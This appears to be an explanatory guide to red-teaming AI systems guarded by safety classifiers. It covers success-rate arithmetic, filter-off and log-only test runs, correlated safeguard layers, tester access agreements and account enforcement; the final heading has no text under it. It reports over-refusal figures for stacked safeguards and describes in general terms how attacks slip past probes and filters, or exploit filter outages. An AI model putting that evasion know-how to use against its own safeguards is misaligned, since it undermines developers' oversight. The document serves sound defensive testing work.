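# Red-teaming an AI system whose safety classifiers are part of the test

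## What a flagged test prompt does and does not show

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a hostile user does. When the target is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the attack is usually a jailbreak, which is one or more prompts meant to get around the safeguards and draw out harmful content. Developers have responded by placing safety classifiers around their models. A safety classifier is a program, usually a trained model itself, that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange for harmfulness or signs of a jailbreak. It flags anything that scores at or above a threshold, and the service then blocks the flagged material, cuts it off, reroutes the request to another model or only logs it. The classifier, threshold and action together make up a filter. The system under test is everything the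 tester wants the result to describe, so it consists of the model, its safety classifiers and the rules that act on their flags.

A tester who sends an attack prompt about a dangerous laboratory procedure and gets back a refusal notice can't tell from the notice whether the classifier prevented harm, because the same notice appears in three different cases. The classifier may have blocked a procedure that the model would otherwise have written out. The model might have refused anyway, in which case the classifier duplicated an existing protection. Or the request may have been harmless, and the classifier responded to its vocabulary.

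Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4 percent of the time against one protected by its first generation of classifiers. The difference is harm that the classifiers prevented. But 14 percent of the attacks failed even without classifiers, so flagging one of those did not prevent any harm.

A developer may deliberately set a classifier to flag some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and set the classifier to also catch a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. Retraining the classifier later cut biology-related reroutings by about 85 percent. A tester who sent the same question about a blood test before and after that update could have recorded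 a flag the first time and an ordinary answer the second. The defence in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) flagged 1.6 percent of a benign test set, and most of those flagged prompts drew no unsafe behaviour from current models.

### The path of a request through a filtered system

An input classifier typically checks a prompt before the model generates anything. If the classifier blocks the prompt, the tester does not learn how the model would have answered. A block can also come from text the tester did not type. According to Anthropic's help pages, the checks cover everything the model takes in, including memory, files and web search results.

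The model can still refuse a prompt that passes the safety classifiers, because its developer has trained it to decline harmful requests. From the outside, that refusal can look just like a classifier's block. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells Anthropic's customers that the two events are distinct but return the same stop reason, "refusal". A separate category field names the classifier that fired, but according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, the field is empty whenever a refusal fits none of the named policy areas. A tester who counts only stop reasons will attribute some of the model's refusals to the classifiers.

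If the model does answer, an output classifier scores the response. The defence in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input classifier with an output classifier that scores the response as the model produces it and can cut it off midway. It is hard to decide whether a response cut off late should count as a successful attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested some of their classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point during generation, but graded the harmfulness of the complete response. They note that this may underestimate the attack success rate, presumably because harmful text can reach the attacker before the classifier flags it.

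If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, a flagged request to one Claude model goes to another, often less capable model, and the tester receives a normal-looking answer. Anthropic's service then keeps that routing for about an hour and can send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute. Because no classifier declines those later turns, the text of the response contains no marker of a handoff, although the usage record still shows which model answered. A tester who overlooks this may attribute mild answers to a model that never received the prompts.

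The last layer is account-level enforcement, which warns, limits or bans users after repeated flags. *Our commitment to community safety*, an OpenAI statement reposted by The AI Brief, mentions disabling an account, banning the same person's other accounts and taking steps to stop new ones. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside trained refusals and system-level classifiers. A test that consists of single prompts from an exempt account does not test this layer, so its results leave out a protection that a real attacker would face.

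An exchange classifier, a newer kind of filter, scores a response together with the prompt that led to it, which helps when an attack has disguised the response to look innocent on its own. Cunningham and colleagues compared one with the older pair of separate input and output classifiers. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is less than half the rate, though two discoveries are too few for a reliable ratio. The two set-ups also guarded different Claude models. The researchers argue that this difference matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

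Other classifiers, called activation probes, score the internal numerical states that the model already computes while generating text, so they add almost no computation. In the final design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier, and the system refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic. A flag from the probe therefore usually leads to a second check but not a refusal. Anyone reading a test log from such a system needs to know which stage it records.

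It is less clear how much protection probes give against a determined attacker. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its final output. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a probe that separated harmful from benign prompts well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the range the probe gave to benign text. That probe used a single layer of a small, older open model, and the simulated attacker knew the defence. Anthropic's probe uses all layers, and its standalone results come from recorded attacks. The findings are compatible, but good separation on plain harmful prompts is evidently weak evidence of how well a probe will detect attacked ones.

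### The basic rates and what each one counts

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak filters (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), give the definition of success that the rest of the arithmetic depends on. Let P be the attack prompt, R the model's response and G the harmful goal. The function Assess returns "allow" or "block", and the function Judge returns "true" if R fulfils G. With a filter on the input, an attack succeeds if and only if

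Assess(P) = allow **and** Judge(R, G) = true.

An attack succeeds only if it gets past the filter and the model complies. A prompt that the filter blocks is a failed attack, even if it would have worked on the model alone. If the filter checks the output, Assess(R) replaces Assess(P).

Each attempt has four possible outcomes, depending on which of the two conditions it meets. The counts below come from two of Wang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard are Meta's input classifiers. MultiJail is a multilingual set of harmful prompts, used here in Bengali, and JailbreakHub is a collection of jailbreaks that people had posted or used in the real world.

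| Outcome of an attack attempt | What happened | Llama Guard, 315 MultiJail prompts | Prompt Guard, 1,000 JailbreakHub prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Flagged, response would be harmful | The filter prevented harm | 0 | 78 |
| B. Flagged, response would be harmless | The flag changed nothing | 15 | 922 |
| C. Not flagged, response harmful | The attack succeeded | 14 | 0 |
| D. Not flagged, response harmless | The model held without the filter | 286 | 0 |

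Wang and colleagues publish rates, and the counts follow by arithmetic. The split between A and B also requires the assumption that the model would have answered each prompt the same way with and without the filter. The split is approximate because a model's answers vary from run to run.

Three rates come straight from the table, and a fourth needs a different set of prompts:

- Detection rate = (A + B) / all attack attempts.
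- Pass rate = (C + D) / all attack attempts, which is 1 minus the detection rate.
- Attack success rate = C / all attack attempts.
- False positive rate = flagged legitimate requests / all legitimate requests.

Llama Guard let 95.2 percent of the MultiJail prompts pass, a poor result for a filter, yet only 4.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was the same with no filter, so the low rate was due entirely to the model. Prompt Guard flagged every JailbreakHub prompt, which brought the attack success rate to zero. Those flags prevented harm in 78 cases, but more than nine in ten fell on attempts that would have failed anyway. On the MultiJail prompts, Prompt Guard flagged nothing, and the attack success rate was again 4.4 percent.

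A high detection rate can also coincide with no gain in safety. Llama Guard flagged 52 of 100 prompts from AutoDAN, an automated attack, but the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time with or without the classifier. The model was far more vulnerable to X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns. X-Teaming succeeded 91 percent of the time against the model alone and just as often behind either of these input classifiers, which let all of it through.

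Readers need to check what published figures measure before comparing them. The "defence success rate" in *DecipherGuard* (2025) is the share of jailbreak prompts that a filter defends against, so it is a detection rate. *GuardrailAgent* reports detection at the input separately from detection overall. On one target model, the values were 0.931 at the input and 0.939 overall, so the later stage added very little.

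The pass rate that Wang and colleagues report means different things for input and output filters. For an input filter, it is the share of malicious prompts that get through, regardless of how the model responds. For an output filter, it counts only harmful responses that the filter fails to catch, and it equals the attack success rate in all their results for the output versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. Llama Guard's attack success rate is nearly the same on the input (22.7 percent) as on the output (22.5 percent), but its pass rates are 70.4 and 22.5 percent, so comparing pass rates alone would make the output filter look about three times better.

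The attack success rate is also imperfect because it depends on the Judge. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the Judge and counted only responses that scored 5 out of 5, so rows B and D include some partly helpful answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out the opposite error, in which a grader wrongly marks a harmless response as harmful and so raises the measured rate.

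False positive rates depend on the choice of legitimate requests. The highest rate Wang and colleagues found was 8.3 percent on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and 22.1 percent, for a different filter, on OR-Bench, whose prompts look toxic but are benign. The 0.05 percent that Cunningham and colleagues report is a share of all live traffic, including attacks, and most live traffic is far from the boundary. These three rates therefore cannot be ranked against one another.

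### Three questions a tester may be answering

To judge how safe the model itself is, add the shares of attempts in rows A and C. The total shows how often the model produces harmful content without external safeguards. Blocked prompts provide no information about this. This may be the most important measure for a model whose weights anyone can download, because system-level safeguards become largely infeasible once the weights are public, as the UK's AI Security Institute notes.

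The detection rate and the false positive rate show how good the filter is, and a tester can measure both on an input filter without grading any responses. They don't show how many of the flags mattered, that is, how the flags divide between rows A and B.

The attack success rate with every part running measures how safe the whole system is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sends each harmful request to the same system twice, once plainly and once with an attack applied, to isolate the effect of the attack. If the system includes a filter, the result covers the model and filter together and doesn't show which of them stopped the attack.

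The AI Security Institute observes that evaluating all safeguards at once is often difficult in practice, but estimating their combined performance from separate tests can be misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed made such an estimate for a stack of seven safeguards, and it was too favourable wherever their data were sufficient to show a difference. More attacks succeeded against the assembled stack than estimated, and the stack refused 83 percent of harmless requests, compared with an estimated 60 percent. Testers therefore need to run the whole system to support a claim about it, and need a run in which the filter does not intervene to support a claim about the model.

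## Choosing which configurations to test

A tester can send the same attack prompts to a system while its filters act on what they flag, only record it, or are turned off. The tester can also remove only one filter. These configurations differ in what the tester can learn about the model and its filters, and in how much the developer must cooperate.

### Filter-on and filter-off runs

In a filter-on run, the filters block, cut off or reroute requests as they would for an ordinary user. Only this run directly measures the attack success rate of the system under test. It is also the easiest to set up, because an ordinary account is enough until flagged requests lead to warnings or a ban. But it does not show how many blocks prevented harm, and a low attack success rate may mean that the attacks were weak.

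A run with the filters off shows how often the attacks draw harmful content from the model itself. It also checks the attack set, because blocking prompts that rarely work on the unprotected model proves little about a filter. The run can't show which attempts a filter would have caught. Turning the filters off often requires the provider's permission. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, for example, lists a "No filters" setting that only approved customers can use. The run also produces harmful text in full, so the tester has to contain it and store the results safely.

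Some developers also supply a helpful-only model, a version without the usual training to refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave US and UK government testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with helpful-only variants for scoring harmful output and measuring capability. If a model answers vaguely about a dangerous procedure with the filters off, a helpful-only run can clarify whether it held back or did not know the procedure. The range of configurations also let the testers develop attacks on the unprotected models first and then refine them against stronger defences, which makes the final filter-on run a harder test.

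### Log-only runs

A log-only run records each flag and lets the exchange continue. Where it is available, it is the most informative configuration, because the tester gets both the flag and the response that a block would have hidden. Every attempt then falls into one of outcomes A to D in the earlier table. Separate filter-on and filter-off runs give only an approximate split between A and B, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and 6.3 percent of the responses still changed.

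The same researchers show why the hidden response matters. They sent 800 attack prompts to Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta, with and without each of several safeguards. An activation probe blocked 514 of the prompts, but the attacks that succeeded with the probe were almost the same ones that succeeded without it (correlation 0.965), because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. A simple statistical check for unusual text blocked only 295 prompts, but the correlation fell to 0.520 because the check stopped attacks that would have worked. A tester who had only the detection rates would have preferred the probe.

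Three large cloud providers offer log-only settings for their general-purpose filters. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that returns what the filter found and takes no action. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* has an "inspect only" mode. Microsoft's version, "Annotate only", again requires approval. In Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the entry for a jailbreak attempt has separate "detected" and "filtered" fields, so an attempt that was flagged but not blocked has "detected" set to "true" and "filtered" set to "false". A newer AWS interface, announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), returns numeric severity and confidence scores, so a tester can later work out the effect of a different threshold.

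Developers that run their own classifiers have to arrange such access themselves. Anthropic, for example, gave the government testers direct access to classifier scores. If a developer offers no log-only mode, a tester can approximate one by saving the prompts and responses from a filter-off run and passing them through the classifier afterwards. This works only if the classifier is the same version and receives the same context as in the live system. If the classifier is an activation probe, the tester also needs the model's internal states.

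Log-only runs need about the same permission and containment as filter-off runs, plus computation for the classifiers. A live filter might end a conversation at the second turn, while the log-only version continues to the tenth. The later turns may therefore contain harmful text that no real attacker could have obtained that way, so the tester should record the first flag that would have ended the conversation. Log-only runs provide little evidence about attackers who adapt, because a human attacker who never meets a refusal has no reason to change tactics. Log-only runs also cannot confirm that the live service blocks what the classifier flags.

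Some defences produce no flag to log. Two of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested change how the model generates its answer. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other queries the model with several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. Testers can measure such a defence only by running the system with and without it.

### Runs with one filter removed

Removing one filter shows how much it adds to the others. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for prompt injection, an attack that uses planted instructions to make a model act against its designer's intentions. With every defence in place, none of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. Without the output filter, 23 did (about 0.5 percent), and no leak scored above 0.1 for severity.

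Removing the output filter raised the leak rate by only half a percentage point. Removing all the other defences didn't raise it at all, since the output filter allowed no leaks on its own. By that measure, neither the output filter nor the other defences contributed much, although together they stopped every leak. When two filters catch the same attacks, removing either one changes little, so a tester who treats that change as the filter's value will underrate both.

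With seven safeguards, removing each in turn takes seven extra runs, and testing every combination takes 128. A log-only run, in which filters record flags but don't block anything, makes many of these unnecessary, because the tester can ignore one filter's flags and recount the attacks that would have got through. This works when the set of prompts is fixed and the filters only allow or block.

### An example with 1,000 attack prompts

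Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attack prompts to a system that has an input filter and an output filter. With both filters off, 300 prompts draw harmful responses. With both on, the input filter flags 800 prompts and passes 200, of which 120 draw harmful responses. The output filter stops 90 of those responses and 30 reach the attacker, so the attack success rate is 3 percent.

| Input filter's decision | Response would be harmful | Response would be harmless | All prompts |
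|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the prompt | 180 | 620 | 800 |
| Passes the prompt | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A log-only run gives every number in this table. Of the input filter's 800 flags, 180 fell on attempts that would have produced harmful responses, and 620 fell on attempts that would have failed anyway. A filter-off run gives only the bottom row. A filter-on run shows the 800 blocks and the 30 harmful responses that were delivered, but not how many of the blocked attempts would have succeeded.

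With the output filter removed, 120 harmful responses reach the attacker, or 12 percent. The effect of removing the input filter is harder to predict because the output filter would then receive another 180 harmful responses and might stop any number of them. Between 30 and 210 would reach the attacker. The tester has to run the system without the input filter, or have the output classifier score every response in a log-only run, to find the exact number.

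Multiplying rates measured separately for each part of the system can give the wrong result, because the prompts that pass the input filter are not a random sample of all the prompts. Here the input filter passes 20 percent of the 1,000 prompts. The model produces harmful content for 60 percent of the prompts that pass and 22.5 percent of those that are blocked, which is 30 percent overall. The output filter misses 25 percent of the harmful responses that reach it. The correct product uses the rate for the prompts that reach each stage, so it is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.25, or 3 percent. Using the model's overall rate of 30 percent instead would give 1.5 percent, half the true figure.

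*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a calculation of the simpler kind, which it labels as illustrative and valid only if the layers are independent. If the model refuses 60 percent of a certain type of attack, the input classifier catches 70 percent and the output filter catches 50 percent, then 6 percent of attacks get through. The book adds that an input classifier hardly helps against instructions hidden in retrieved documents, because it cannot see them. In its example, adding the classifier reduces the success rate of those attacks only from 80 to 76 percent. A filter's overall detection rate is therefore a poor guide to its performance against attacks that arrive by a route it does not check.

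Multiplying can also give a result that is too high. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, found that some advanced attacks evaded filters but became less effective against the model. A prompt that passes the filter is then less likely than average to draw a harmful response. They found the opposite pattern with two Llama models, which resisted most attacks. The attacks that did succeed tended to be stealthier and passed the filters more often. The tester can't know the direction of the error without observing both outcomes for the same prompts.

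### How correlation changes the result

For two layers, a formula gives the size of the error. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attack prompts that each layer admits, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures on the same prompts. The share that both layers admit is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the failures are independent, ρ is zero and only the product remains. Two layers that each admit 20 percent then together admit 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent. At ρ = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, for a total of 12 percent. At ρ = 1, the layers fail on exactly the same prompts, so together they admit 20 percent, the same as one layer alone.

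The formula also fits the first two stages of the invented example if the model counts as a layer that "admits" a prompt by answering it harmfully. The model admits 30 percent, the input filter admits 20 percent, and both admit 12 percent, which gives a ρ of about 0.33. Even this modest correlation doubles the share that gets past both, from the 6 percent that multiplication predicts. A correlated second layer helps less than its separate rate suggests, but it still helps if it stops anything the first layer admits. Here, the input filter reduces harmful responses from 300 to 120.

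Alotaibi and Ahmed, who use this formula to analyse stacks of safeguards, point out two limits. The formula assumes that both layers judge the same input, but in a real system an earlier layer may change what a later one receives. Also, ρ can reach 1 only if the two layers admit the same share of inputs. In the invented example, ρ could not exceed about 0.76, so a tester should not rank pairs of filters by ρ alone.

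### Measuring parts separately and measuring the whole

There are three ways to ask whether two safeguards fail together, and Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people often confuse them:

- **Same behaviour:** Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, and see whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
- **Same prompt:** Give both safeguards an identical prompt and see whether both let it through. The correlation formula needs this measurement.
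- **Assembled system:** Attack the complete system. This is the situation that a real attacker faces.

A harmful request might get past each of two safeguards when each is tested with its own tailored prompt, even if no single prompt gets past both. Testing them separately would then make the pair look weak, although together they might stop every attack. Results for the assembled system can differ from those for either safeguard alone because the layers affect one another and limit which prompts can work.

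The researchers measured all three on a stack of seven safeguards: a filter for improbable text, the statistical check for unusual text, two activation probes, a guard model (a safety classifier that checks both prompts and responses), the instruction that encourages refusal, and the voting method. The main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open model that refuses relatively little, and they repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat. An automated attacker that knew the defences pursued each of 100 harmful requests three times.

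In the same-behaviour test, most of the apparent overlap in the safeguards' weaknesses arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without safeguards. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and two runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguards had a similar correlation of 0.62. Without those two runs for comparison, a tester might have concluded that the safeguards had a common flaw.

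The same-prompt test also needed a filter-off run. Two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 shared prompts, so both returned the model's own responses. Their correlation was therefore 1.000, which could be mistaken for perfect joint failure. Two others blocked very few prompts. Before looking for overlap between filters, a tester should check that each one has some effect on the attacks being tested.

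To test whether separate measurements could predict the whole, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a request as a predicted success only if the attack had succeeded against every safeguard separately. For legitimate requests, they predicted a refusal if any safeguard had refused on its own. They then tested the assembled stack:

| What they measured | Predicted from separate runs | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
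| Attack success, all seven safeguards, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Attack success, without the guard model, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Attack success, without the guard model, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| False refusals, all seven, 100 benign prompts, Vicuna | 60% | 83% |
| False refusals, all seven, 400 OR-Bench prompts, Vicuna | 90% | 99.5% |

The estimates from separate runs were too favourable. The difference in the first row is too small to mean much, because the guard model stopped nearly every attack. Removing it raised attack success from 2.3 to 57.3 percent, so the other six safeguards provided little protection against this attack. Testing the full stack with the filter on would not have revealed this.

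Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but for attack success, chance probably explains a good part of them. The attack is a random search that succeeded on about 74 percent of requests against unprotected Vicuna, and its runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, two such runs would both succeed on only about 67 percent of requests, an apparent drop of seven points with no safeguard present. For three of the four pairs they tested, the researchers predicted 65 to 67 percent and measured 72 to 76 percent, a gap about as large as chance alone would produce.

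The false refusals are stronger evidence of interaction. They involved no random search, and the 60 and 83 percent figures were the same in all three repetitions. Of the 100 benign prompts, the stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The researchers' explanation is that the refusal instruction and the voting method together produced refusals that neither caused alone, and that the probes then read internal states those methods had already altered.

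The sizes of these gaps may differ in current systems. Both models are small and old, all the attacks used a single turn, and a different kind of attacker changed the guard model's result considerably.

### Testing the whole system and the model alone

Much published research tests attacks only on models without filters. Xin and colleagues examined how well such attacks work when the system also has filters. They collected 417 harmful prompts, paired each with a benign prompt on the same topic, and tested ten published attacks and six filters across seven models. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. One attack succeeded on 99 percent of requests against Mistral-7B, a small open model, but OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard each flagged practically all of that attack's prompts. Testing with the filters off would make this attack look highly effective, but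 in its published form it would be almost useless against a product with either filter.

That supports testing the whole system, though the result is less reassuring than it sounds. A product has only its own filters, which may not include whichever of the six works best against a given attack. Another attack succeeded 90 percent of the time against GPT-4-Turbo, and OpenAI's moderation service missed 32 percent of that attack's attempts. Prompt Guard caught nearly everything in the study, but it also flagged every benign prompt, so its detections don't show that it can recognise an attack. Researchers also designed most of the attacks to defeat models, not filters.

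The main results also list the model's attack success rate and the filter's pass rate separately. For the attack on GPT-4-Turbo, these were 90 and 32 percent, so between 22 and 32 percent of attempts both passed the filter and drew a harmful response. A log-only record would give the exact percentage.

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) argues that testers should prioritize testing the whole system. Users and attackers interact with the complete product, including account-level enforcement that the model alone lacks. The paper also recommends testing safeguards independently where possible, because a strong safeguard may hide a weakness in another.

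The model's own resistance matters most when a filter stops working. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business applications, documents an optional setting for its connection to Amazon's filters that lets requests through unchecked if the filter service returns an error or takes too long. By default, the software rejects those requests. In the invented example, a complete filter outage would raise the attack success rate from 3 to 30 percent. If outages occurred 1 percent of the time, the average would rise only to about 3.3 percent, but an attacker who noticed an outage could send all their attacks during it.

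Filters can also change while the model stays the same. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching only that attack. Such a change makes earlier filter-on results out of date, but filter-off results remain valid until the model changes.

The same model may also appear in another product with weaker filters or none. Microsoft lets approved customers turn its filters off. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a Claude model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners can use. Sometimes a filter is missing by accident. On Microsoft's support forum, Varshney (2025) answered a customer whose custom filter worked in the test interface but not when the same model was called by an agent (a program that uses the model to carry out tasks). Testing the filter only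 in the test interface would have missed this problem.

A filter-off result does not measure a product's everyday safety. A model with a 30 percent attack success rate may be acceptable if filters reduce that rate to 3 percent and the developer can keep them running everywhere the model is available. The filter-off result shows how much the product's safety depends on keeping those filters running.

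If a developer will grant only one special configuration, log-only is usually the best. It supplies the filter-off result for defences that only allow or block, and it shows which harmful responses each filter would have stopped. The tester still needs filter-on runs through every product the claim covers, to confirm that flags lead to blocks and to see how attackers respond to being blocked. Without log-only access, the next best option is to run the same prompts several times with the filters on and several times with them off. The repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary, and so how precisely the tester can estimate how many blocks prevented harm.

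## Access for testers whose prompts will be flagged

A tester who sends attack prompts from an ordinary account may lose the account before completing a filter-on run. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from jailbreaking the company's models without prior authorisation. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. A block does not by itself indicate a violation, so one flag on a harmless question need not lead to further action.

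Many testers use the API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the model. Anthropic warns these customers when violations across their account pass certain thresholds. It can also put an entire organisation on hold, so a tester who uses an employer's account may cause uninvolved colleagues to lose access too.

### How bans and limits distort a result

Banning testers' accounts can make a filter look worse than it is, because the bans mostly remove prompts that it would have caught. Suppose two testers each plan to send 500 prompts from their own accounts, one using attack method A and the other method B. The filter flags 80 percent of method A's prompts and 10 percent of method B's, and the developer bans an account after 40 flags. The first account lasts for about 50 prompts and the second for about 400. Together the testers record 80 flags in 450 prompts, a detection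 rate of about 18 percent. If both had finished, the rate would have been 45 percent.

Reporting the two methods separately avoids this error, although 50 prompts give only a rough estimate for method A. Other mistakes make the system look better than it is. A tester might count the 550 unsent prompts as failed attacks, or a script might record a rate-limit error as a refusal. A tester who holds back the prompts most likely to cause a ban changes the planned test set.

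### What to agree in writing first

Written permission from the developer can prevent most of these problems. Anthropic also applies its policy to people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so they should not rely on the provider's permission alone. The two sides should settle at least these points:

- the scope, meaning the models, products and safeguards to test, the kinds of attack, and whether testers may try to get round a limit or ban
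- the accounts for the test and the people who will use them
- the start and end dates, and whether the developer will keep the model and filters unchanged in between
- the content that testers may request and the point at which they should stop
- a named contact who can quickly restore an account after a wrongful ban
- where the tester will store harmful outputs, who may read them, when to delete them and what either side may publish

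A named contact is useful because ordinary appeals are slow and usually fail. Anthropic reports 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and 1,700 overturned bans, about 3 percent. Many of those users had presumably broken the rules, so a legitimate tester's chances may be better, but a tester with a fixed end date can't wait for a decision.

The testing schedule often suits the developer better than the testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. In that time, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. With a longer test, though,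 the developer may change the model so much before release that the results no longer describe the released version.

### What each level of access adds

The table compares six kinds of access. A developer can combine them, for example by giving a tester an account that is exempt from bans and shows classifier scores.

| Access | What it adds to the evidence | Risk it adds for the developer |
|---|---|---|
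| Public interface only | Results for the service as users meet it, including account-level enforcement | Little beyond the risk from any other user |
| Account exempt from bans | A complete run, with repetitions | A stolen or misused account keeps working despite its flags |
| Visible flags | A way to tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal | The tester learns which attacks the filter misses |
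| Classifier scores | The distance of each prompt from the threshold, and the effect of other thresholds | Leaked scores could help attackers find weaknesses |
| Log-only mode | Each flag together with the response that a block would have hidden | The tester receives harmful text and learns how the classifier decides |
| Filter-off model | The model's behaviour without its filters | A dishonest tester could use the model to cause harm |

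The risks don't rise steadily from top to bottom. Charnock and colleagues class the ability to turn classifiers off as "black-box" access, their shallowest category, because the tester still sees only prompts and answers. They class seeing the classifiers' responses as "grey-box" access and inspecting the classifiers directly as "white-box" access. The main risk of a filter-off model is that the tester will misuse it or lose control of its outputs, while details of a classifier could help attackers target every product that uses it. So a developer could reasonably provide a filter-off model but withhold classifier scores, or do the reverse.

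The same researchers argue that developers could already offer grey-box access safely. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, access to only the information each tester needs, and logs of what testers do. The model can stay on the developer's servers. These precautions seem practical, though the researchers acknowledge that they take staff time. The researchers also judge leaks to be unlikely, but they don't base this on measured leak rates.

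### Recording what testers could see

A test report should state which flags, scores and technical details the testers could see. An outsider who sees only a refusal may not know what to change. A tester who sees flags knows when the filter caused the refusal, and one who also sees scores can tell whether a change brought the prompt closer to the threshold. Such a tester therefore usually needs fewer attempts than an outsider to find an attack that works.

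If well-informed testers fail, the result is stronger evidence of protection than the same failure by outsiders. If they succeed, the weakness is real, but the number of attempts probably understates the effort an outsider would need. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Its discoveries therefore don't directly show how quickly an ordinary attacker would succeed.

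Outsiders sometimes get useful feedback too, such as the category field in Anthropic's API, so the comparison should be with what users of that particular product see.

Hidden flags can also leave testers unsure whether they have succeeded. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a winning prompt had to get answers to all five test questions "without prompting moderation". A participant who couldn't see the moderation flags would not know whether a prompt that seemed to get all five answers had also avoided moderation.

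### Testing account-level enforcement

Testing through an exempt account doesn't test account-level enforcement, and testing a pre-release version may not either. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that testers encounter the company's full policy enforcement, misuse detection and misuse response only when they use the released system as a customer would.

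A developer can recover part of the missing evidence by recording each warning or ban it would have issued to an exempt account. These records show when the developer would have enforced its rules, but not whether a ban takes effect or what an attacker does after a warning.

Testing the rest requires a separate run on ordinary accounts, with the developer's consent. The staff who review flagged accounts should not know which ones belong to testers, because they might treat those accounts differently. The main measurement is the number of attack attempts before each action, such as the first warning, the first limit and the ban. Testers should also count the harmful responses they received before each one.

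That count matters because even a low attack success rate gives a persistent attacker many chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the ban comes after n attempts, the attacker receives sn harmful responses on average. The chance of receiving at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, 3 percent of attacks succeeded with both filters on. At that rate, an account that lasts 20 attempts yields 0.6 harmful responses on average and has a 46 percent chance of yielding at least one. If the account lasts 200 attempts, the average rises to 6 and the chance exceeds 99 percent. These figures assume that attempts are independent. They will be wrong for an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, since most later attempts may then succeed.

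One account gives only one observation, so the run needs several accounts. Some may still be open when the test ends. Testers should report these separately, because leaving them out would make enforcement look faster than it is. They should also keep watching the accounts after the last prompt and report the elapsed time. If a script sends 500 prompts in an hour and a reviewer closes the account the next day, the count of 500 mostly reflects the script's speed.

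Other traffic on the account can also affect the test. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company acts when an organisation's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds". If that rate is a share of all the organisation's prompts, an account used only for attacks will give an unrealistic result, so the tester and developer should agree beforehand on a realistic mix of attacks and ordinary prompts.

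This run measures how long a single account lasts before it is banned. An attacker might then open another account. Anthropic's policy forbids this, and a tester needs explicit permission to try it. OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and it invites reports of ways to evade restrictions, suspensions and bans.

### Options for testers without an agreement

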